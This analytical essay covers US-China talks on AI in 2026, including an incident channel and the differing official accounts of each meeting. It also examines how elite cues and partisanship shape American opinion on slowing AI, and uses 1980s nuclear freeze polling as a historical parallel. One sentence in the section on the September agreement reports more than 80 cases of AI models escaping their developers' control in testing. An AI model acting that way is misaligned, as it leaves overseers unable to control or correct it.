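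Better evidence of influence would be an unofficial proposal that later appeared in an official agreement. One candidate comes from Xiao, whose Tsinghua centre runs the talks with Brookings. In an essay online by May 2026, she proposed that the two countries explore a channel for AI incidents, especially ones whose cause is uncertain. The governments agreed to create such a channel in September 2026. But hotlines are an old idea, and the Hugging Face break-in in July gave officials a reason to think of one themselves.

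### The September 2026 agreement

American and Chinese economic officials discussed the channel on 20 September as they prepared for Xi's state visit to Washington (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). "First" apparently excludes the Geneva talks. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

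Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending an alert matters most. If officials had to report every loss of control in testing, OpenAI alone would already have generated more than 80 alerts, by the company's own count in California's lawsuit. A requirement to report only damage to the other country's systems might leave the channel unused for years, so nobody would have practised using it when a serious case came.

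An incident channel also suits rivals who intend to keep racing, because it makes either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack without requiring either to build less. In the first section's game, it would encourage restraint mainly by raising $p$, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, if years of honest alerts built some trust.

Testing models before release is closer to restraint. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such testing. Two weeks later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging best practices leaves each country free to release any model it likes, whereas requiring models to pass a test could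 delay a dangerous one.

### Two accounts of the same meeting

After most of these meetings, each government published its own account. Comparing them shows which parts both were willing to put their names to.

| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
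| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No autonomous AI in major military actions | Prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

The US and Chinese names for the September dialogue differ less than they seem to. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, including today's chatbots, so the agreement does not show that the two countries will discuss machines far more capable than people. Beijing's announcement used "artificial intelligence". 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), which reported Bessent's speech to Chinese readers,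 put "super intelligence" in quotation marks, as a foreign phrase.

The word "benefits" may matter more than the name. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but if it also covers benefits, Chinese officials have an opening to ask for American chips and technology. They could then treat export controls as part of the subject, while the Americans treat them as separate.

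Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. Bessent first told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said they had agreed that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only the start of a war. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and the Chinese one, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and didn't mention the military. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans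 in charge of military AI*.

The governments also left Bessent's version out of every written statement after the meeting, VOA reports. If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one in Lima, but the evidence for it is weaker. A cautious researcher would count only what appears in both sides' accounts as agreed. By that rule, the two countries agreed in 2024 on nuclear weapons, in September 2026 on a dialogue and a channel, and in Shenzhen on little more than the general idea that people should control AI.

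An omission doesn't necessarily mean the two governments disagree, because each chooses what to publicise. After the September visit, Beijing, not Washington, revealed that the two militaries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Chinese officials may have similar disagreements about military AI, or may dislike announcing limits on their own forces.

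### Whether the November round took place

On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin still described the round as upcoming, so the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on the 19th evidently didn't count as that round. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place.

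That doesn't prove that they cancelled the meeting. The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an odd date for American officials to choose, so the report may have been wrong or the meeting may have been postponed. Officials may also have met without publicity. For now, this round is best recorded as unconfirmed.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while leading the dialogue with China. In the CNBC interview he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. He had given no such warning in his speech ten days earlier.

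The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it may also depend on matters unrelated to AI. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China Focus says that climate cooperation between the two countries relied on their leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew his in his first term. A quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could similarly end the AI dialogue, even if both governments were as worried about AI as before.

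## Whether opinion follows leaders or constrains them

If Trump and Xi agreed to limit AI together, American voters might adopt their leaders' view of the deal, and today's polls would be of little use in predicting how they would receive it. Or voters might punish or reward leaders for the deal, in which case the polls give some idea of what a president could agree to without losing support.

A single poll can't separate these possibilities. Let $o$ be public support for a policy and $\ell$ be leaders' support for it:

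$$o = \beta \ell + u, \qquad \ell = \gamma o + v$$

Here $\beta$ is how far the public follows leaders, $\gamma$ is how far leaders follow the public, and $u$ and $v$ are everything else, such as the news. Opinion and policy tend to move together if either $\beta$ or $\gamma$ is positive, or if an event like the Hugging Face break-in alarms both the public and leaders at once. Researchers estimate $\beta$ by randomly varying what people hear from leaders, and $\gamma$ by randomly varying what leaders hear about the public.

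### When leaders' messages move opinion

An elite cue is a signal from a leader, party or expert that people use to form an opinion. Political scientists disagree about whether people learn from the message or just check which party the messenger belongs to. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, argue that the answer depends on the issue. In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans, they ran nine experiments on foreign policy questions. All four groups of respondents read a short description of each issue, and three also read an expert view. The wording was the same for all three, but one group saw it attributed to experts of no stated party, one to Democratic experts and one to Republican experts.

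The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how many Democrats agreed with the expert view on two of the issues. That view was that the United States should continue not to retaliate against China's alleged currency manipulation, and that it should adopt "cap and trade", which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits.

| Who endorsed the view | Democrats agreeing: China's currency | Democrats agreeing: cap and trade |
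|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13% | 59% |
| Experts of no stated party | 36% | 60% |
| Democratic experts | 29% | 58% |
| Republican experts | 25% | 47% |

Few people in either party had agreed with the experts on currency, so almost any messenger could persuade them. Among Republicans, a message from Democratic experts cut the odds of opposing the expert view, rather than sharing it, by 80 percent, and one from Republican experts cut them by 82 percent. On cap and trade, the parties were already 41 points apart. Democrats ignored the neutral experts and moved away from the policy when Republicans endorsed it. Among Republicans, only Republican experts made a measurable difference.

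Three issues fell between these extremes, with party gaps of 18 to 26 points. On these, Guisinger and Saunders found that neutral experts and people's own party could change minds, but the other party generally couldn't. In September 2026, party gaps on slowing AI were 14 and 22 points, so AI may belong near this middle group. If so, scientists could still persuade some people in both parties, but a Democratic leader's endorsement would do little among Republicans. This is a rough guide at best, because the experiments are from 2012.

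The other party's support can also make people less favorable to an international agreement. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade deal, and people liked it less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. An AI agreement that Trump signed might therefore lose the support of some Democrats who would have welcomed the same text if someone else had signed it.

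People don't always follow their party. Alley (2023) found that party cues shifted opinions on military alliances widely within both parties, though some people held rigid views. In other experiments, politicians' endorsements only modestly raised their supporters' backing for a policy. How far the policy was from what those supporters already wanted mattered more.

Ordinary people can also influence each other. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes experiments in which respondents supported a foreign policy more when they heard that most other respondents supported it. News that large majorities support AI rules may therefore increase that support. The effect of party leaders varied much more by issue. Trump voters cared less than others about what party elites in Washington thought, but this doesn't show how much they care about what Trump thinks.

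### Warnings about China from Biden and Trump

In September 2023, researchers tested whether a warning about China divides Americans when a party leader delivers it. They randomly assigned 3,335 Democrats and Republicans to read either nothing or a summary of real intelligence reports about China's military, spying and trade practices. The summary came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Readers then wrote what they thought of it.

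Support for tougher policies rose whoever gave the warning. Across three messengers, two parties and four policies (more military spending, less scientific exchange, less trade, and aid for strategic industries), all 24 estimated effects were positive. None of the gaps between the parties grew by a statistically significant amount, and Biden's warning narrowed the gap on scientific exchange. However, Democrats and Republicans didn't come to like each other any better.

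A similar experiment in 2019 suggested that a warning from Trump drove the parties apart. By 2023 both parties already saw China as a threat, which probably explains why the results differed. This fits Guisinger and Saunders' finding that partisan messengers matter less when the parties already agree.

For AI, this suggests that a politician of either party can use race framing without putting off the other side. Supporters of a deal can't count on the same advantage, because the experiment included no message that played down the threat from China. The comparison group did neither the reading nor the writing, so some of the rise may have come from spending several minutes thinking about China.

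Few if any researchers have published an experiment on party cues and AI. The closest recent experiment is a registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026 but didn't vary what any party said. It randomly varied which identity participants reflected on, such as their economic identity, and then asked them to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

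The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one from the AI investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed in content, so voters may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the speakers.

### Party gaps since 2024

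Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's action against state regulation "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI and led both parties, and voters, to consider where they stood. The polls seem at first to fit this explanation. In June 2024, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted a careful approach, but by September 2026 the parties differed considerably.

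The table also includes two polls from earlier in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers local data centres, and Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute question about government reviews of advanced models. The Politico figures are for people who voted for Harris or Trump in 2024, and the other figures are for Democrats and Republicans.

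| Date | Cautious answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Prefer a "careful controlled approach" to being first | 75% | 75% | 0 | TIME |
| February–March 2026 | Oppose new data centres nearby | 57% | 38% | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June 2026 | Require a formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Blaze |
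| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |

The rows don't form a trend, because each comes from a different question. The 2024 wording also appealed to people worried about foreign adversaries. The Politico question proposed a policy, while AP-NORC asked only about speed. Wording can change the party gap even within a single survey. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, the gap on a temporary ban was 17 points when the alternative was no regulation and 8 points when it was guardrails. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties in AP-NORC's poll called keeping AI under human control a high priority. Earlier in 2026, Democrats and Republicans were also about equally likely to say that the government had done too little on AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

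The difference between the 14-point and 22-point gaps may also be due to sampling error. If each party's supporters made up about 40 percent of each September poll, the margin of error for that 8-point difference is roughly 8 points.

The timing doesn't isolate Trump's influence either. Amodei called for a slowdown the day before Politico's interviews began, and Trump first dismissed such warnings the day they began. The Blaze notes that earlier that month Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Democrats may have been following Sanders, Republicans may have been following Trump, or both may have been reacting to the news.

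Questions repeated over time are better evidence that the two sides have moved apart. In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024. By 2026, Republicans' views had improved and Democrats had almost no favourable views of them.

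The gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polling measures Trump's effect on his followers only if conservatives would have become as worried as liberals had he stayed silent. Liberals might have become more worried because Trump promoted AI, or they might have been reacting to job losses or to the companies themselves.

Trump's voters have also kept views on AI that he doesn't share. In May 2026, Politico reported that only 13 percent of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles. They split evenly, at 42 percent each, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had all argued that regulation could give China the lead, yet most voters chose stricter rules.

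Politico could check for a quick effect by comparing Trump voters interviewed before and after his 14 September attack on the slowdown, but with about 250 of them a day, the margin of error for the difference between two days would be almost 9 points. Interviewing the same people before and after a major speech would be more precise. An experiment would be better still, with researchers describing a joint US–China limit on AI to four randomly assigned groups. They could attribute it to Trump in one group, Democratic leaders in another, scientists in a third and nobody in the fourth, then compare the answers within each party.

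### Why hawks can sell agreements more easily

A president who wants a deal with a rival has to convince other politicians that it is safe. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why this is easier for a hawk. In their model, each politician weighs spending at home against gains abroad:

$$U = (1 - m) + g\,\frac{m}{m + m_F}$$

where $m$ is the share of resources their country spends on its military, $m_F$ is the rival's share, and $g$ is how much the politician values the international prize. Hawks have a higher $g$. Setting the derivative to zero gives each politician's preferred level of spending:

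$$m^* = \sqrt{g\,m_F} - m_F$$

Suppose both countries spend 0.20. A hawk with a $g$ of 0.80 is content with that and would want to cut only if the rival did. A dove with a $g$ of 0.45 would prefer to cut to 0.10 even if the rival cut nothing. The president knows more than most senators about whether the rival will comply, so if a hawkish president signs a treaty, senators can infer that the rival will probably keep it. They can't infer this when a dove signs, because he would want to cut whether or not the rival did.

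Doves can still win approval for a treaty, but they have to offer something in return for the endorsement of a respected senator who knows defence and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the bargain, because a hawkish expert would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

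In 1972 Richard Nixon, a known hawk, won Senate approval of his nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2. He promised a new submarine and a new bomber while seeking approval, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they had been determined to build them anyway. Jimmy Carter, whom many saw as a dove, needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for the next treaty in 1979. Carter had asked for defence spending to rise by 3 percent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter conceded about 4 percent that December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan weeks later and he withdrew the treaty.

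Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few agreements, chance could easily account for the difference.

On AI, Trump seems to have the hawk's advantage, since senators know how much he wants to win. If he agreed to limits with inspections, Republican senators would have reason to think the inspections worked. However, in the model some presidents are too hawkish to accept even the smallest cut the rival would settle for, and Trump may be one of them. His reputation on China is also mixed, because his government has licensed sales of powerful chips there. A senator who thought he wanted an AI deal mainly to help a trade deal would see his signature as weaker evidence that the inspections worked.

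A Democratic president might have to win endorsements for an AI agreement with China by promising tighter chip controls or more money for military AI. Either could undo part of the agreement. A treaty that capped the training of large models while both sides spent more on autonomous weapons would reduce one danger and add to another. China might also refuse to sign if it expected these measures, though Kreps and colleagues found that Moscow didn't seem to object to the extra spending that Carter and Obama promised.

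### How opinion could bind a president

Elections are the most direct way for public opinion to constrain leaders. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In *responsiveness*, politicians in office adjust their decisions because they fear the voters. In *selection*, voters choose politicians who already agree with them.

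To test responsiveness, Tomz and colleagues asked members of Israel's parliament to consider an imagined crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. To test selection, the researchers asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates, and security policy mattered about as much as economic policy. So $\gamma$ seems to be above zero, at least for war. But an AI agreement is harder to understand than an air strike, and the experiment told every participant the parties' or candidates' security policies. In a real campaign, few people vote on AI except over data centres.

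Trump can't run again, so fear of losing the next election constrains his party more than him. Voters who want to punish Republicans over AI also have no obvious alternative. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that his overall approval in July was 34 percent, but 69 percent among Republicans, whose votes his allies in Congress need most.

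Congress is the second route. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by a group of political scientists, notes that the vote matched public opinion but doesn't claim that opinion caused it. Governors and state legislators had their own reasons to oppose the provision. A president can also go around Congress. After Republican leaders failed twice to pass a measure blocking state regulation, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026).

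Bipartisan agreement among politicians may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* finds that state legislators of both parties often cooperated on AI at first, when neither party owned the issue and lawmakers deferred to nonpartisan experts. The parties cooperated less once AI became tied to subjects they already disagreed on and bills moved from mild measures to firmer ones, and a limit on training advanced AI would be one of the firmest.

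Treaties face the highest barrier, because two-thirds of the senators voting must approve. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty that most of the public supports. In 2010 the Senate approved Barack Obama's nuclear arms treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26, with about a third of Republicans in favour. Just before the vote, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty, so public opinion can hardly have forced senators' votes either way.

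A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, as Trump effectively did with the September 2026 dialogue. But a successor can drop such an agreement just as easily, which makes it less valuable to China. Limits on private laboratories would probably also need a new law, which would require majorities in both houses.

Politicians can respond only to the opinion they think the public holds. Seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024 found that American foreign policy leaders consistently underestimated how much the public supported engagement with the world. If they make the same mistake about AI, a president could turn down an agreement that most voters would have accepted.

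### Nationalist opinion in China

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they could still fear an angry public. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks get their advantage from voters' power. Leaders who don't depend on voters have less need to persuade the public that a deal is safe, so doves among them have more freedom to make one. His examples are the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated with Ronald Reagan, and Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, who made peace with Israel's hawkish prime minister Menachem Begin.

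On this theory, the most promising pair for an AI agreement would be an American hawk and a Chinese dove. It is unclear whether Xi is a dove, since he has called for international AI rules but also leads a national effort to catch up with the United States. Both of Goldfien's cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often such pairs fail. Leaders also fear punishments other than losing elections. For example, Egyptian Islamists who opposed the peace with Israel assassinated Sadat in 1981.

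An autocrat may also have to satisfy senior officials or generals. Goldfien points out that these people often know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does, so a hawkish reputation wouldn't help persuade them. If the Chinese military thought an AI limit was dangerous, Xi couldn't reassure it just by being known as tough on America.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss studied how the Chinese government handles nationalist protest. It allowed large anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argues that allowing protests helps the government convince foreigners that it can't back down, while stopping them leaves it room to compromise. In her account, nationalism does constrain the government, because protests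 can get out of hand, but the government has a lot of influence over when this happens.

If Chinese negotiators said that the public would never accept American inspectors, it would be hard to tell whether they were reporting existing opposition or encouraging it. Most Chinese people already suspect American motives, which would make opposition easier to encourage. An agreement that looked like a concession to Washington would probably cause more anger than one that China had proposed or that bound both countries in the same words. Few if any researchers have tested this for AI. One test would be to describe identical limits to random groups of Chinese respondents as an American demand, a Chinese proposal or a United Nations plan.

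## What the nuclear freeze polls of the early 1980s show

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher in Massachusetts, wrote a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons while keeping the ones they already had. Pollsters soon asked Americans about this "freeze", and some changed its conditions to see how much support it would lose. Few if any pollsters have done the same for a joint limit on AI.

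In the early 1980s, "freeze" could mean either of two rival policies. A resolution by Senators Kennedy and Hatfield called for an immediate freeze, while one by Senators Jackson and Warner called for a freeze only after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their forces to equal levels (Lowenthal and Freedman, *Nuclear Freeze*, a 1982 briefing for Congress). President Ronald Reagan endorsed the second, which his staff had helped to write. According to TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, it would have put no restraints on new weapons until the two countries agreed on reductions. A poll respondent who favoured "a freeze" might therefore have agreed with Reagan or with his opponents.

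### Support under different conditions

Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a March 1982 Newsweek poll in which 60 percent favoured a nuclear freeze, though 43 percent had not heard of the freeze campaign. In a New York Times/CBS poll in mid-1982, 72 percent supported freezing American and Soviet arsenals at their existing levels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*.

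The most exact question wording comes from Gallup, which interviewed 1,540 adults in person in May 1983 for the National Association of Evangelicals. It asked about an agreement with the Soviet Union for "an immediate, verifiable freeze". Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 60 percent of evangelicals and 75 percent of everyone else favoured it. Evangelicals made up 17 percent of the sample, so overall support was about 72 percent.

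| Poll | Condition | In favour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek, March 1982 | None stated | 60% | Maar |
| New York Times/CBS, mid-1982 | Both countries freeze at present levels | 72% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| The same | The freeze gives the Soviets an advantage | 30% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Both countries freeze, with verification | 72% | Christianity Today |
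| The same | The United States freezes alone | 22% | Christianity Today |

In the first pair, support fell by 42 points, so at least 58 percent of freeze supporters would have dropped it if it put the Soviets ahead. In the second pair, at most 31 percent of supporters would have frozen only American weapons. Most support for the freeze depended on the Soviet Union joining it and not gaining an advantage from it.

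This drop in support is much larger than the one America's New Majority Project found for AI in 2024, when the prospect of China leading cut support for domestic limits by 16 points. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Respondents in 1982 had to suppose that the Soviets would have an advantage, while the 2024 poll only raised the possibility of China taking the lead. Neither the 1982 question nor the newer ones specified how large the rival's advantage would be.

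Surprisingly, two polls found the same 72 percent support for a freeze, though only one used the word "verifiable." People may have assumed that any real agreement would include checks, or opinion may have changed between the polls and hidden the word's effect.

In Gallup's poll, about three-quarters of the public didn't think the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection. At least 48 percent of adults must therefore have favoured a verifiable freeze while doubting that the Soviets would accept the inspections it needed. Jim Bell, the consultant who analysed the poll, concluded that people were treating the question as hypothetical. He was probably right, but their answers are still meaningful, because someone can clearly favour a deal with inspections while expecting Moscow to refuse them. The public's pessimism about inspections also turned out to be wrong, because the missile treaty that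 Reagan signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987 provided for on-site inspections in both countries.

### Fear of the war and distrust of the Soviets

The conditions mattered even though nearly everyone feared nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Report Card on Arms Race* (1985) summarises polls by the Public Agenda Foundation in which 89 percent of Americans thought nobody could win a nuclear war, and 68 percent thought it was only a matter of time before the missiles were used if both sides kept building them instead of negotiating. But 61 percent agreed that the Soviets had cheated on "just about every treaty or agreement" they had signed. At least half of Americans must therefore have believed both that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the Soviets habitually cheated. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever the interviewer read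 out, but this is unlikely to explain figures as high as 89 percent.

In *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* before the 1984 election, Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble argued from surveys like these that Americans no longer saw the Soviets in black and white and were ready for more far-reaching arms control agreements. They also found that people held contradictory positive and negative views of the Soviets. The conditional questions help to explain how these views fit together. People wanted an agreement because they feared war, but they would accept only certain agreements because they distrusted the Soviets.

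In the first of three studies of American attitudes to nuclear disarmament in White (1986), people who didn't support a moratorium on nuclear weapons were considerably more hostile towards the Soviet Union than people who did, and more willing to defer to experts. Hostility to China may likewise predict opposition to a joint limit on AI. Deference to experts, however, could increase support for a limit, because several heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

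### From polls to ballots

Lowenthal and Freedman report that the freeze was also on 28 state and local ballots in November 1982 and won on 25. The campaign group Nukewatch counts about 18 million votes, of which 10.7 million, or 59 percent, were in favour. New Jersey held a non-binding vote on whether to support a "mutual" freeze, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

Ballots don't offer a "don't know" option, so it is fairer to compare the votes on the freeze with the answers of poll respondents who gave an opinion. Excluding those with no opinion raises support in Gallup's 1983 poll from 72 to about 82 percent, which is 23 points more than the freeze's share of the vote. Voters had heard months of argument from both sides, and midterm voters aren't typical of all adults. The places that voted weren't typical either, but that probably makes the gap more striking, since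 campaigners had reason to start where they expected to win. Evidently, a proposal can have the support of four in five people who give an opinion and still face a fairly close vote once there is a campaign against it.

Reagan was part of that campaign. In November 1982 he said there was "no question" that foreign agents had helped instigate and sustain some big demonstrations. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Forsberg replies that Reagan's main source seemed to be an article in *Reader's Digest*. A poll for TIME after the referendums found that 32 percent of Americans saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June. In the same poll, 54 percent thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before.

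But there is no sign that the accusation reduced support for the freeze, which was as high in Gallup's May 1983 poll as in the New York Times and CBS poll a year earlier. People seem to have become more suspicious of the campaigners without turning against their proposal. If the same is true of AI, Trump's attacks on the company heads who want a slowdown may do more harm to their reputations than to support for slowing down.

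### What Congress did

The House of Representatives first voted on the freeze in August 1982. It voted 204 to 202 to replace a call for an immediate freeze with a call for one that would follow reductions to equal levels, a position close to Reagan's. If one member had switched sides, the substitute would have failed on a tie.

The following May, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the resolution called for an immediate freeze but left negotiators to decide when and how to achieve one, consistent with keeping the two countries' nuclear capabilities equal overall. Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a clause that would end any freeze if reductions didn't follow within a specified time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the resolution as non-binding and largely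 symbolic.

Reagan rejected the resolution the next day. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1983), he pointed out that it asked for both a freeze and a stable balance, and argued that an immediate freeze would prevent the balance. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's version, setting it aside without a vote on the proposal itself (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*, 1983). The United States never adopted a freeze.

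Congress put more pressure on Reagan through weapons funding. In December 1982 it refused to pay for immediate production of the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement with this and write that no modern president had lost such a vote before, though Congress only delayed the money. The next summer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, six senators and representatives made their support for the MX depend on a new American offer in the arms talks, and got a person of their choosing added to the negotiating team. The freeze's supporters never had the votes to impose it, but these few members in the middle got concessions because Reagan needed their votes for the MX.

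### Reagan's re-election

Many people supported both the freeze and Reagan, who won 49 of the 50 states in November 1984 against Walter Mondale, a freeze supporter. In Gallup's 1983 poll, only 34 percent of the public disapproved of how Reagan was handling nuclear arms. Even if all of them favoured the freeze, another 38 percent of adults, more than half of the freeze's supporters, favoured it without disapproving of his handling. The same overlap appeared in November 1980, when, according to Maar, a freeze proposal in western Massachusetts passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan won.

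The issue also carried little weight. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, wrote that arms control and nuclear war had not been significant political issues. In a Los Angeles Times (1985) poll two months after the election, seven in ten people said they seldom or hardly ever worried about nuclear war. A year earlier, 38 percent had told the Public Agenda Foundation that all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. Some people must have thought nuclear war likely without worrying about it much, which is a reason not to infer how people will vote from their answers about human extinction from AI.

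Maar gives two further reasons. First, politicians used the movement's popularity while weakening what they promised. Second, in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, so voters who feared nuclear war could now see him as the candidate with a plan to end the danger. His aides had already been looking for a way to take over the movement's appeal. In the spring of 1982 one argued that by adopting the language of a freeze, they would "win the propaganda battle".

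### Why Reagan turned to arms talks

In a January 1984 speech, part of which The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour broadcast, Reagan said that living in the nuclear age "makes it imperative that we do talk". The Soviets had left the arms talks a few weeks earlier. Within four years, he and Gorbachev had agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement had to do with this.

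The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, credits anti-nuclear movements worldwide with a large influence. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues more narrowly that protest has helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. Maar's evidence from the Reagan archives supports at least the narrower claim. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". On 9 May Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons, and by the end of the month the White House had a group working against the freeze. The Federation of American Scientists says Reagan's proposal was largely meant to deflect opposition to the MX and to defence spending. It attributes his earlier offer on missiles in Europe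 to pressure from European peace movements and allied governments.

These records are good evidence that the White House was worried, but they are mostly about how to win an argument. A government can propose talks to quiet its critics without intending to agree to anything. Two and a half years after those proposals, the federation gave the Reagan administration a D for the priority it put on arms control.

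Other historians think Reagan would have sought agreements anyway. Paul Lettow portrays him as determined to abolish nuclear weapons, and Martin and Annelise Anderson give a similar account. Maar objects that they neglect domestic politics. Reagan himself explained in the January speech that the United States could "now offer something in return" for Soviet compromises, which implies that his military build-up had made negotiation possible. The public may have found that convincing. According to the *1986 Chicago Council Survey*, the sense of military weakness Americans felt in the 1970s had receded by the mid-1980s.

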